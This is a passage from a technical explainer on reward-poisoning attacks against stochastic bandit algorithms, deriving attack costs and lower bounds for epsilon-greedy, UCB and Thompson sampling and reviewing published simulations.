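For the usual schedule $\epsilon_t=cK/t$, the exploration probabilities sum to at most $cK(\log T+1)$. Each non-target arm is therefore pulled on the order of $c\log T$ times, and the gaps contribute on the order of $c\log T$ times their sum to the cost.

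The noise allowance grows more slowly. Over N pulls it amounts to a multiple of

$$N\beta(N)=\sigma\sqrt{2N\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}},$$

which increases roughly with the square root of N. Putting $N\approx c\log T$ gives Corollary 1. For fixed K, $\delta$ and c, the attack cost is

$$\hat O\Big(\Big(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\Big)\log T+\sigma K\sqrt{\log T}\Big),$$

where $\hat O$ leaves out constants and factors of order $\log\log T$. The proof already replaces the target's radius by the larger $\beta(\tilde N(T))$, so the result survives the repair. Some non-target arm may be ahead of the target in pulls early on, but with high probability that phase ends after a number of rounds that does not depend on T, so it adds only a constant.

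The oracle attack, which knows the true means, also has to change the reward by at least the gap on every exploration pull. Not knowing the means therefore adds only the term with $\sqrt{\log T}$, which becomes negligible next to the first term over a long enough horizon. Zuo (2020) proved in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* that the first term is unavoidable up to constants for the same schedule.

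Corollary 1 hides the constant c, which can matter more than anything else in the formula. With two arms, the schedule $\epsilon_t=1/t$ corresponds to c = 1/2, and a learner using it pulls arm 1 about six times in 100,000 rounds under attack. For a gap of 0.1, the logarithmic regret guarantee of Auer and colleagues requires a c of more than 500 in the same notation. A learner with c just above 500 would choose at random for about the first 1,000 rounds and pull arm 1 about 2,800 times in all. If the attacker lowered the reward on each of those pulls by 0.1 plus a small allowance for noise, the changes would total nearly 300.

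The attacker can use the same formula against any exploration schedule, but must change the rewards by a larger total amount when the learner explores more. If the exploration probability never decayed, this total would grow in proportion to T, so constant exploration is a possible defence.

### Simulations

Jun and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with Gaussian rewards. The target arm had mean 0, and they varied the other arm's mean, keeping it above 0. The learner explored with probability 1/t in round t, and the attacker used $\delta=0.025$. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each and averaged the total absolute change the attacker made to the rewards.

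With a noise level of 0.1, the average attack cost grew in proportion to $\log t$ for every gap tested, and grew faster for larger gaps. This fits the theory, since the learner explores arm 1 about $(\log t)/2$ times and each such pull eventually adds about one gap to the attack cost.

They then fixed the gap at 1 and varied the noise. To separate the two terms of Corollary 1, they plotted the logarithm of the cost against $\log\log T$, where growth with $\sqrt{\log T}$ has slope 1/2 and growth with $\log T$ has slope 1. All the curves approached slope 1, but more slowly when there was more noise. The gap term thus comes to dominate the noise term, as the corollary predicts. However, the experiment covers a narrow range of $\log T$, which is only 11.5 after 100,000 rounds.

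The third test used a gap of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1, as in the worked example. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. Under attack, it pulled arm 1 the other 6 times, which is about what exploration alone should produce, since one initial pull plus the expected exploration pulls comes to 5.1.

All these simulations use c = 1/2, so the learner explores very little. They confirm how the attacker's total change to the rewards grows, but that total would be much larger if the exploration schedule used the constants that Auer and colleagues require.

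Liu and Shroff simulated the same attack, again with exploration probability 1/t, a noise level of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, but with $\delta=0.05$ and 100 trials. Their own attack, which imitates the oracle, had a slightly higher attack cost than this one.

The worked example suggests why. Both attacks subtract 0.74 at the first pull of arm 1. At the second pull, after 100 pulls of the target, Liu and Shroff's attack subtracts another 0.43 because it calculates each perturbation without counting the earlier surplus. The attack designed for epsilon-greedy subtracts nothing, relying on the learner to compare plain averages, in which an old perturbation counts as much as a new one.

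### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes the learner pulls the target arm first, so that the attacker has a target average from which to calculate a ceiling when the other arms get their initial pulls. Jun and colleagues assume this for convenience and note that the results hold for any initial order, with more complicated notation.

Knowing the noise level is a more substantial assumption, since the attacker needs $\sigma$ to compute the radius. If the attacker overestimates $\sigma$, the attack still works but uses larger perturbations. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 in the worked example would raise the first perturbation from 0.74 to about 1.40. If the attacker underestimates $\sigma$, the ceiling is too close to the target's average, and the target is no longer guaranteed to win every exploitation round.

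The proof also puts no upper limit on the size of a perturbation. In the example, the learner has to accept a reward of −0.618 from an arm with mean 0.1 and noise level 0.1, which is more than seven noise levels below the mean. Zeng and colleagues object that a system collecting clicks or star ratings would discard an out-of-range value or flag it as suspicious. This objection applies most strongly to the first perturbation, which also contributes the most to the attack. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis.

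## How does the attack on UCB work?

UCB ranks arms by their average reward plus an uncertainty bonus. The attacker cannot change this bonus, and it keeps growing while an arm is not pulled. Keeping the target's average above all the others is enough against epsilon-greedy, but UCB eventually pulls the other arms again as their bonuses grow. Jun and colleagues therefore push each non-target arm's average below the target's by an additional fixed margin.

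### Why suppressed arms come back

In round t, an arm with N pulls has a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/N}$. While the learner pulls other arms, N stays the same and $\log t$ rises, so the bonus eventually makes up for any fixed shortfall in the average. Take a noise level of 0.1 and an arm with four pulls whose average is 0.5 below the target's. Its bonus is $0.15\sqrt{\log t}$, which reaches 0.5 after about 67,000 rounds. With eight pulls and the same shortfall, the arm would stay away for about 4.5 billion rounds. (Both figures leave out the target's own bonus, which is tiny by then.)

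The attack on epsilon-greedy keeps the other arms' average rewards two confidence radii, $2\beta(N_K)$, below the target's. This gap is too small against UCB because the radius shrinks as the learner pulls the target. After many pulls, the gap is close to $4\sigma\sqrt{(\log N_K)/N_K}$, or about four thirds of the target's bonus. With two arms, the learner then returns to arm 1 whenever that arm's bonus exceeds seven thirds of the target's. Since the bonus is proportional to the inverse square root of the pull count, this happens whenever arm 1's pull count is below $(3/7)^2$, or about 18%, of the target's.

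In the long run arm 1 would get about 15.5% of rounds. If its true mean is above the target's, the attacker would have to change the reward by roughly the gap between the two means each time arm 1 is pulled, and the total change would grow linearly in T.

### The perturbation formula

The attacker does nothing in the first K rounds, in which the learner pulls each arm once. Afterwards, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker applies the smallest perturbation that achieves

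$$\hat\mu_i(t)\le\hat\mu_K(t-1)-2\beta(N_K(t-1))-\Delta_0.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the extra margin, which the attacker chooses. It is not an arm's gap, despite the notation. The rest of the right-hand side is the ceiling from the attack on epsilon-greedy, because the target's average and pull count do not change in a round when the learner pulls another arm.

As against epsilon-greedy, the attacker subtracts the amount by which the arm's recorded total, made up of its genuine rewards minus all earlier perturbations, exceeds the highest total that the ceiling allows:

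$$\alpha_t=\Big[N_i(t)\,\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\sum_{s<t,\;I_s=i}\alpha_s-N_i(t)\big(\hat\mu_K(t-1)-2\beta(N_K(t-1))-\Delta_0\big)\Big]_+.$$

UCB's bonus does not appear in the formula, so the attacker does not have to keep track of the learner's indices.

Because the attacker waits until round K + 1, the target arm already has an average reward when the attacker needs one, regardless of the order of the initial pulls. But the attacker's first perturbation of an arm then has to correct an average of two rewards, so lowering that average by 0.1 takes a perturbation of 0.2.

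In an example with two arms, arm 1 has mean 0.1 and the target has mean 0. The noise level and the margin are both 0.1, and $\delta=0.05$, which makes $\beta(1)$ about 0.312. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every reward equal its arm's mean. After two rounds both arms have the same bonus, so in round 3 the learner pulls arm 1, which has the higher average. The ceiling is

$$0-2\times0.312-0.1\approx-0.725.$$

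Arm 1's two genuine rewards add up to 0.2, so the attacker subtracts $0.2+2\times0.725=1.65$. The learner then records −1.55 for an arm whose reward is normally about 0.1. An outlier detector can easily flag a single perturbation of this size, as Ma (2021) warns in *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*.

### How often a suppressed arm can return

The proof again assumes event E, in which every pre-attack average stays within its confidence radius. Suppose the learner pulls arm i in round t for at least the third time, and let s be the round of the previous pull. Only the arm's first pull came during the initial K rounds, so the attacker was already active in round s and enforced

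$$\hat\mu_i(s)\le\hat\mu_K(s)-2\beta(N_K(s))-\Delta_0.$$

Arm i's average has not changed since then. The target's average may have fallen, but by less than $2\beta(N_K(s))$, for the same reason as in the proof for epsilon-greedy. So at the start of round t, arm i's average is still more than $\Delta_0$ below the target's.

Since the learner pulls arm i anyway, its index must be at least as high as the target's. Its bonus has to make up the whole difference:

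$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i(s)}}>\Delta_0+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_K(t-1)}}.$$

The target's bonus is positive, so arm i's bonus must exceed $\Delta_0$. Solving for the number of pulls gives $N_i(s)<(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log t$. The pull in round t adds one more. Arms with only one or two pulls need no proof, and a single bound covers both cases:

$$N_i(t)\le2+\frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t.$$

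With $\sigma=\Delta_0=0.1$ and ten million rounds, $\log T$ is about 16.1 and the bound is 147 pulls for each non-target arm. With two arms, the target gets at least 9,999,853 pulls.

This is about a quarter of the standard UCB bound under the oracle attack with the same margin, where the constant is 36 instead of 9. The oracle subtracts a fixed amount and leaves the noise in the rewards, so a non-target arm's average can by chance be one bonus too high. The standard proof accounts for this by adding a second bonus, which doubles the distance to cover and quadruples the number of pulls. The adaptive attacker corrects the average itself after each pull, so a lucky run of rewards cannot raise it above the ceiling.

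The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, compared with $1-2\delta$ for epsilon-greedy. UCB makes no random choices, so the proof does not need a separate bound on exploration.

Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for fake data. Their attack also limits both the pulls of each non-target arm and the attack cost per arm to the order of $\log T$ divided by the square of a margin. Unlike altered rewards, fake records add to the arm's pull count, which shrinks its bonus. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) proposes attacking the data a UCB learner starts with, both to widen the difference between the averages and to make the non-target arms' bonuses small.

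### What the attack costs

The cost analysis follows the one for epsilon-greedy, with the margin $\Delta_0$ added. If event E holds and the attacker perturbs arm i in round t, its perturbations to that arm through round t average at most $\Delta_i+\Delta_0+3\beta(N_K(t-1))+\beta(N_i(t))$ per pull.

The inequality from the previous proof helps to simplify this. Because $\Delta_0$ is positive, arm i's bonus must be larger than the target's whenever arm i returns, so arm i has fewer pulls than the target. The target's radius is then no larger than arm i's, which gives

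$$\sum_{s\le t,\;I_s=i}\alpha_s\le N_i(t)\big(\Delta_i+\Delta_0+4\beta(N_i(t))\big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on arm i's own pull count and never falls as that count grows, so the bound still holds between perturbations, unlike the corresponding bound for epsilon-greedy.

Jun and colleagues overlook a small exception. When an arm is pulled for the second time, the target may have been pulled only once, as in round 3 of the example. The target's radius is then $\beta(1)$ instead of $\beta(2)$, which adds at most $6(\beta(1)-\beta(2))$ to the bound. In the example this is about 0.37, too little to matter over ten million rounds.

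Theorem 2 combines the two bounds. Write $\tilde N=2+(9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ for the limit on pulls. If $T\ge2K$ and $\delta\le1/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner pulls the target at least $T-(K-1)\tilde N$ times, and the attack cost is at most

$$\tilde N\sum_{i<K}(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)+\sigma(K-1)\sqrt{32\tilde N\log\frac{\pi^2K\tilde N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

The first term is the total change needed to move each non-target arm from its true mean to the margin below the target's mean, counted once per pull. The second term allows for estimation error and adds $4\tilde N\beta(\tilde N)$ per arm. In the two-arm example with ten million rounds, the first term is about 29 and the second about 26, so the attacker changes the rewards by at most 56 in total.

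Corollary 2 simplifies the theorem for a fixed $\delta$. The learner makes at most on the order of $K+K(\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ non-target pulls, and the attack cost is

$$\hat O\Big(\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log T\Big)\sum_{i<K}(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)+\sigma K\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{\Delta_0}\sqrt{\log T}\Big)\sqrt{\log\Big(1+\frac{K\sigma}{\Delta_0}\Big)}\Big),$$

where $\hat O$ again leaves out constants and factors of order $\log\log T$. If the margin is proportional to the noise level, this becomes

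$$\hat O\Big(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\log T+\sigma K\log T\Big).$$

Against epsilon-greedy, the noise level is multiplied by only $\sqrt{\log T}$. The difference is due to the margin, which the attack on epsilon-greedy does not use. Its allowance for estimation error also shrinks as the averages become more accurate. Against UCB, the attacker must also lower the reward by the margin, here about one noise level, on each of the roughly $\log T$ pulls.

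### Choosing the margin

A larger margin makes each perturbation larger, but UCB then pulls the non-target arms less often. The upper bound on those pulls falls with the square of the margin, while the perturbation per pull grows only linearly. A larger margin therefore lowers the total perturbation as long as UCB still pulls those arms many times.

The table shows the two-arm example with different margins. Theorem 2 gives the limits on pulls and cost over ten million rounds. The last two columns again assume that every reward equals its arm's mean.

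| Margin | Pulls of arm 1, at most | Attack cost, at most | First perturbation | Round in which arm 1 next returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 582 | 145 | 1.55 | about 29,000 |
| 0.1 | 147 | 56 | 1.65 | about 129,000 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 24 | 1.85 | about 3.8 million |
| 0.4 | 11 | 11 | 2.25 | about 14 billion |

Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.4 adds only 0.6 to the first perturbation but cuts the upper bound on the attack's total perturbation by about four fifths.

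Increasing the margin helps little beyond $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which is 0.4 in the example. Few returns are left to prevent, and a larger margin mostly makes the unavoidable perturbations larger. An attacker who knows T can set the margin near this level from the start.

Jun and colleagues define the attack to allow a margin of zero, but the theorem gives no guarantee there because the limit on pulls becomes infinite. With that margin, UCB would still pull arm 1 in about 15.5% of all rounds.

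### Simulations

Jun and colleagues simulated the attack on the same kind of two-arm Gaussian bandit they had used for epsilon-greedy, this time with $\delta=0.05$ and 100 trials of ten million rounds each.

One group of experiments fixed the noise level at 0.1 and varied the margin. The attack cost fell as the margin rose, in line with the table. The other group fixed the margin at 0.1 and varied the noise. The cost eventually grew almost linearly with $\log t$, as Corollary 2 predicts.

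Both groups showed a large early perturbation and slow growth afterwards. This perturbation lowers arm 1's average so much that the target has the higher index for many rounds.

In their experiment, the learner under attack pulled the target in all but 2 of the ten million rounds, compared with 156 times without an attack. UCB should pull the target about 156 times if the gap is close to the noise level, because the target's bonus can cover a shortfall of one noise level for roughly $9\log T\approx145$ pulls.

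With a margin of one noise level, the theorem allows almost the same number of pulls of arm 1 under attack. In the simulation, UCB pulled arm 1 only once after its initial pull, and a single perturbation kept UCB from pulling it for nearly ten million rounds.

The large difference comes from the step in the proof that allows the target's average to fall by two radii. After one pull of the target, two radii are more than six times the noise level. The average could fall that far only if the first reward had been extremely high, so most of the allowance usually remains as extra distance between the arms. In the worked example, arm 1 starts 0.725 below the target's long-run average, although the proof relies on a distance of only 0.1.

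The margin determines how long this extra distance keeps UCB from pulling an arm again. To prevent a third pull for ten million rounds, the attacker has to push the arm's average after two pulls about 8.5 noise levels below the target's. The two radii account for 6.2 noise levels, so a margin of about 2.3 is enough. The description of the simulation does not give the margin for this run. With a margin of one noise level, UCB would avoid arm 1 for the rest of the run only if the target's first reward happened to fall at least about 1.3 noise levels below the target's mean.

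Otherwise the learner returns to arm 1, and the limit of 147 pulls is quite accurate. In the worked example with a margin of 0.1, the learner pulls arm 1 for the third time around round 129,000. A genuine reward of 0.1 raises the arm's average from −0.725 to −0.45. The bonus falls by less, from 0.73 to 0.59, so the index rises and the learner pulls arm 1 again.

By now the target has enough pulls to raise the ceiling to −0.104, and the attacker does not step in until arm 1's average reaches it. Even then, the bonus is far larger than the margin. The learner pulls arm 1 about 90 times in a row before the bonus shrinks enough for it to stop, and the attack cost jumps from 1.65 to about 19. By round ten million, arm 1 has more than 140 pulls and the cost is close to 29.

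Such jumps would be hard to see in a curve averaged over 100 trials, because when the learner returns to arm 1 depends strongly on the target's first reward. If that reward is one noise level lower, the learner returns to arm 1 around round 3.8 million instead of round 129,000. Zuo later replaced the fixed margin with one that grows each time the learner pulls the arm.

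## What is the least the attacker must spend?

When the margin equals the noise level, the attack on UCB requires a total perturbation on the order of $\log T$. If the margin is large enough, one perturbation per arm suffices and the total grows only with $\sqrt{\log T}$. No attack on UCB can achieve a slower-growing total, whereas an attack on epsilon-greedy requires a total on the order of $\log T$.

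### When the attacker knows the horizon

A suppressed arm can return only once its bonus, which is $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/n}$ after n pulls, exceeds the attacker's margin. Zeng and colleagues express this as a waiting time. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a margin of $3\sigma m$ keeps the arm away until at least round $e^{nm^2}$. To keep it away through round T, the attacker needs a margin of

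$$\Delta_0=3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}.$$

The attacker can therefore act early with a large margin or late with a smaller one. Lowering the average of n rewards by the gap plus the margin takes a total perturbation of

$$n(\Delta_i+\Delta_0)=n\Delta_i+3\sigma\sqrt{n\log T},$$

leaving aside the radii. Both terms grow with n, so it is cheapest to act at the first pull. In the two-arm example with a gap and noise level of 0.1 and ten million rounds, the total is 1.3 after one pull, 1.9 after two and 22 after a hundred. (The attacker in Zeng and colleagues' model has to wait for many pulls anyway, because fake records with legal rewards cannot create a large margin.)

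Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows T should choose a margin on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. The attack cost is then on the order of $K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, plus a term from the gaps that no longer grows with T. Their attack begins only after the initial pulls, so the single perturbation of each non-target arm comes at its second pull. A margin of $3\sigma\sqrt{(\log T)/2}$ is enough to prevent a third pull.

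Their conclusion that an attack designed for a particular algorithm can be better than the oracle attack holds for an oracle with a fixed margin, whose cost grows with $\log T$. But their appendix shows that the best oracle margin for a known horizon also grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$, which brings the oracle's cost down to the same order as that of the algorithm-specific attack. The lower cost comes from the large margin, which the oracle can also use.

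If the attacker does not know $T$, any fixed margin eventually becomes too small, and from then on the number of non-target pulls grows with $\log T$ again. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could achieve the lower attack cost without knowing $T$.

### A margin that grows with each pull

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, showed that this is possible up to a factor of order $\log\log T$. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2024.) The attacker increases the margin each time the learner pulls the arm. When the learner pulls arm i for the nth time, the attacker enforces the same kind of ceiling as Jun and colleagues, but replaces their fixed margin $\Delta_0$ with

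$$3\sigma e^{n}.$$

The margin is about 8.2 times the noise level at an arm's first pull, 22 times at the second and 60 times at the third. The learner returns to an arm only after the arm's bonus has caught up with the old margin, and the attacker then makes the margin e times larger. The attacker doesn't need to know the horizon or the current round number.

For convenience, Zuo assumes that the learner pulls the target first. The attacker can then perturb the very first reward of every other arm.

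The proof again assumes event E. Suppose the learner has pulled arm i n times and pulls it again in round t. As with the fixed margin, the target's average has fallen by less than two radii since the attacker last set the ceiling, so it is still more than $3\sigma e^n$ above arm i's average. Arm i's bonus has to make up this difference:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}>3\sigma e^n,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log t>n\,e^{2n}\ge e^{2n}.$$

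Taking logarithms once more gives $n<\tfrac12\log\log t$. The pull in round t adds one, so from round 3 on

$$N_i(t)\le\left\lceil\tfrac12\log\log t\right\rceil.$$

This function grows so slowly that it allows at most two pulls of each non-target arm until about round $5\times10^{23}$, whereas the fixed margin of one noise level allowed 147 pulls over ten million rounds.

### What the growing margin costs

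The accounting is the same as for the fixed margin. If event E holds and arm i has N pulls at its latest perturbation, the perturbations of that arm add up to at most

$$N\big(\Delta_i+4\beta(N)+3\sigma e^N\big).$$

Since N is less than $1+\tfrac12\log\log t$, the exponential is less than $e\sqrt{\log t}$. The margin thus never exceeds what the attacker would need with full knowledge of the horizon by more than a factor of e and some $\log\log T$ terms. Summing over all non-target arms gives Zuo's Theorem 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the attack cost is

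$$\hat O\Big(K\sigma\sqrt{\log T}+\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i\Big)$$

for every horizon T at once.

For two arms with a noise level of 1, a gap of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the radius $\beta(1)$ is about 3.12. If both first rewards equal their means, the first perturbation of arm 1 is

$$\Delta+2\beta(1)+3e\sigma\approx1+6.2+8.2=15.4.$$

The theorem guarantees only that this keeps the learner off arm 1 until round 1,618, because the target's first reward might have been very high. If that reward was average, the two radii add extra margin, and the learner stays off arm 1 for about ten billion rounds. If it does return, a second perturbation would bring the total to at most about 52. A third pull of arm 1 could not happen before about round $10^{47}$, which is later than the bound above because the proof drops a factor n.

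At any horizon a real system could reach, the attack therefore consists of one or two perturbations per arm, so the double logarithm, though it matters for the theorem, makes little difference to an attacker.

Zuo also extended the attack to Thompson sampling. In the version Zuo attacks, the learner draws a number for each arm from a bell curve centred on the arm's average reward, with variance equal to one divided by the arm's pull count, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The attacker uses a margin of $4e^n$ plus a constant that depends on K and $\delta$. Again, each non-target arm gets on the order of $\log\log T$ pulls, and the cost grows with $\sqrt{\log T}$. The noise level does not multiply the $\sqrt{\log T}$ term here, because the width of the bell curve does not depend on the noise level.

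### A lower bound for UCB

To show that an attacker cannot do much better, Zuo considers two arms with Gaussian rewards. Arm 1 has the higher mean, by a gap of $\Delta$, and arm 2 is the target. If T is large enough and the attacker spends less than

$$\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-1,$$

then with probability 0.9 the learner pulls arm 1 more than T/26 times. A successful attack has to keep arm 1 to a vanishing fraction of the rounds, so it must spend at least this much. The bound applies to every possible attack, including one by an attacker who knows the horizon and the true means.

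For the proof, suppose the learner pulls arm 1 at most T/26 times, and look at the last round t in which it pulls the target. The target's index must be at least as high as arm 1's in that round:

$$\hat\mu_2+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_2}}\ge\hat\mu_1+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_1}}.$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the pull counts before the round. If the attacker has spent $C_1$ on arm 1 and $C_2$ on the target, the averages are at most $C_1/N_1$ and $C_2/N_2$ away from their pre-attack values. These in turn lie within one radius of the true means if event E holds, which Zuo assumes with $\delta=0.1$. Since the target has more pulls than arm 1, money spent on raising its average has less effect, and

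$$\frac{C_1+C_2}{N_1}>\Delta-\beta(N_1)-\beta(N_2)+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_1}}-3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_2}}.$$

The target has at least about 25 times as many pulls as arm 1. Its bonus is then at most a fifth of arm 1's, and its radius is less than 0.29 of arm 1's. That leaves 2.8 of the original 3 in front of arm 1's bonus term, minus 1.29 radii. Because $N_1$ is at most T/26, the 1.29 radii amount to no more than $2.58\,\sigma\sqrt{(\log t)/N_1}$. The difference is 0.22, and multiplying by $N_1$ gives

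$$C_1+C_2>N_1\Delta+0.22\,\sigma\sqrt{N_1\log t}.$$

UCB pulls every arm once at the start, so $N_1$ is at least 1. The bound follows, and it subtracts 1 because the last target pull may come before round T.

The constant 0.22 is so small because one inequality has to cover every pull count up to T/26. Under a cheap attack arm 1 has only a few pulls, and then its radius is a constant that does not grow with T. For a single pull, the inequality before rounding requires a cost of about

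$$\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}-\beta(1),$$

and at long horizons a higher pull count only raises the requirement. An attacker who knows T can succeed with one perturbation of at most $\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}+4\beta(1)$. For two arms and a known horizon, the least possible cost is therefore $\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, up to a constant multiple of the noise level.

For an unknown horizon, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of order $\log\log T$. Zuo suggests that this factor comes from not knowing T, but does not prove it. Part of the factor comes from rounding in the proof. If the proof keeps the factor n in $\log t>n\,e^{2n}$, the noise term exceeds $\sqrt{\log T}$ by a factor of only about $\sqrt{\log\log T}$.

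Zuo states that the lower bounds generalise to more than two arms, but does not give the details. The attacker should then incur a separate cost for every arm that is better than the target. UCB abandons a clearly worse arm without any perturbation, but an attacker who does not know the means cannot identify such an arm from its first reward. The published attack therefore suppresses all non-target arms, and its cost includes a $\sqrt{\log T}$ term for each.

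Thompson sampling has a similar lower bound. If the attacker spends no more than $\Delta+0.1\sqrt{\log T}$, the learner pulls arm 1 more than T/10 times with probability 0.81. All these results let the attacker change rewards by any amount. An attacker who can add only legal rewards before deployment has to make far more changes, according to *Beyond Reward Suppression*, which still cites Zuo's bounds as matching.

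### Why epsilon-greedy costs more to control

Against epsilon-greedy, Zuo proves a lower bound on the order of $\Delta\log T$. The learner has two arms and explores with probability $2c/t$, so exploration lands on each arm with probability $c/t$. If T is large enough and the attacker spends no more than

$$\frac{c\,\Delta\log T}{6},$$

then with probability 0.8 the learner pulls arm 1 more than T/4 times.

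The proof starts from the exploration pulls. With high probability, exploration alone gives arm 1 at least $\tfrac12c\log T$ pulls, whatever the attacker does. Now consider the last exploitation round in which the learner pulls the target. If the learner pulls the target in at least three quarters of all rounds, this round falls in the second half of the run. At that moment the target's recorded average must be the higher one, which requires a total perturbation of at least

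$$N_1\big(\Delta-2\beta(N_1)\big).$$

Once arm 1 has been pulled enough times, its radius is less than a third of the gap. The expression is then at least $N_1\Delta/3$, and substituting the minimum number of exploration pulls gives the bound.

UCB's exploration depends on the recorded averages, so after one large perturbation the learner stops pulling arm 1 and gets no new genuine rewards to correct that arm's average. Epsilon-greedy explores at random, regardless of the averages, so a large perturbation cannot prevent the next exploration pull. Each such pull returns a genuine reward that exceeds the target's by the gap, on average. The attacker must eventually cancel this excess, and the number of these pulls grows with $\log T$.

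In an earlier version of the paper, Zuo called UCB "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. The later result on Thompson sampling complicates this, because that algorithm is also randomised but its attack cost has the same order as UCB's. Thompson sampling centres its draws on the recorded averages, so it almost never chooses an arm with a very low average. Epsilon-greedy is protected because the attacker cannot influence its exploration.

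The protection this gives depends on the constant c. With the gap and noise level both at 0.1 and c = 500, roughly what the regret guarantee requires, Zuo's lower bound over a million rounds is 115. With c = 1/2, as in Jun and colleagues' simulations, the bound does not apply at any realistic horizon. The radius falls below a third of the gap only after about 280 pulls, and the guaranteed minimum of $\tfrac14\log T$ exploration pulls reaches 280 only when T has more than 480 digits. Controlling epsilon-greedy takes more reward corruption than controlling UCB in the long run, but over a million rounds an epsilon-greedy learner that explores too little can take just as little corruption to control as UCB.

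### Zuo's experiments

Zuo compared the growing margin with Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, using two Gaussian arms and 20 trials per setting, each a million rounds long. The target had mean 0, so the other arm's mean equalled the gap. The table gives the average attack costs, and its last column gives the expected size of a single perturbation at arm 1's first pull, $\Delta+2\beta(1)+3e\sigma$. Zuo does not state $\delta$, so the calculation uses 0.05, as in Jun and colleagues' UCB simulations.

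| Noise level | Gap | Jun and colleagues' attack | Zuo's attack | One perturbation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

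The calculated values are close to the measured ones, which suggests that nearly all of the attack cost came from one perturbation. This agrees with the earlier version of the paper, where Zuo reports that the learner pulled the non-target arm only once. At the lowest noise level, two of the differences between calculated and measured values are too large for chance to explain in an average of 20 trials, so the runs may have differed slightly from the description.

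When the noise level and gap are both 1, the attack with the growing margin costs 15.9, about a fifteenth of the older attack's 241.7. Much of this difference depends on how the older attack was set up. Its cost rises by roughly 118 when the gap goes from 1 to 2, so the learner must have pulled arm 1 about 118 times. This is what one would expect from a fixed margin of one noise level, for which the theorem allows 126 pulls.

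A larger fixed margin, such as four noise levels, would have done far better. The first perturbation would be about $2\times(1+6.2+4)\approx22.5$, and in most trials the bandit would not pull arm 1 again. The remaining difference from 15.9 is mainly because Zuo's attacker corrects one reward and Jun and colleagues' attacker corrects two.

The experiments also cannot show how the attack cost grows with T. A typical first perturbation stays effective for about ten billion rounds, so the attack would cost the same over a thousand rounds as over a million. The experiments do support the predicted dependence on the gap and the noise, since the cost rises by about one unit per unit of gap and about 14 units per unit of noise.

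Attacking Thompson sampling took more total reward corruption than attacking UCB when there was little noise, and less when there was a lot. With a gap of 1, Zuo measured 13.9 for Thompson sampling and 2.4 for UCB at a noise level of 0.1, and 25.0 and 30.7 respectively at a noise level of 2. This matches the theory, in which the noise level multiplies the $\sqrt{\log T}$ term only for UCB.

The published lower bound for UCB is far below these amounts. With a noise level of 1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, it is only about 0.8 (or 1.8 in the earlier version, which does not subtract 1). The inequality before rounding gives about 9.2. With probability at least 0.9, an attacker who spends less than 9.2 cannot keep arm 1 below about 38,000 pulls. Zuo's attack spends 15.9 on average, which is less than twice that minimum.

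## What changes when rewards must stay within a fixed range?

The attacks on UCB that change rewards the least in total rely on one very large perturbation per arm. This isn't possible in a click log, where rewards can't go below 0. Suppose the news site runs UCB for a million rounds and the attacker wants it to show article 3, which has a click rate of 0.3. If article 1 has been shown once, its bonus grows to $1.5\sqrt{\log T}\approx5.6$ by the last round. To keep UCB from showing article 1 again, the attacker would have to push its average about 5.6 below article 3's, but even an average of 0 is only 0.3 below.

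UCB therefore returns to article 1 almost immediately, and the attacker can only record another zero. UCB stops returning when the bonus has shrunk to about 0.3, which takes roughly 330 pulls for each of articles 1 and 2. Over these pulls, the attacker erases about 300 real clicks in total. With perturbations of unlimited size and $\delta=0.05$, one perturbation per article would have been enough, and the two would have totaled at most about 25.

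*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) analyses bounded rewards for a strong attacker, mainly to design a defence in which the learner verifies some rewards. In its model, rewards must lie between 0 and 1 both before and after the attack. The attacker can therefore subtract at most the reward itself, and cannot lower a reward of 0. Star ratings from 1 to 5 fit the model after rescaling.

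Their version of UCB uses the bonus $\sqrt{8(\log t)/N}$. This is almost twice the bonus that Jun and colleagues' rule gives for clicks, so the learner explores more. The rest of this section uses the larger bonus unless otherwise noted.

### How often UCB must pull every arm

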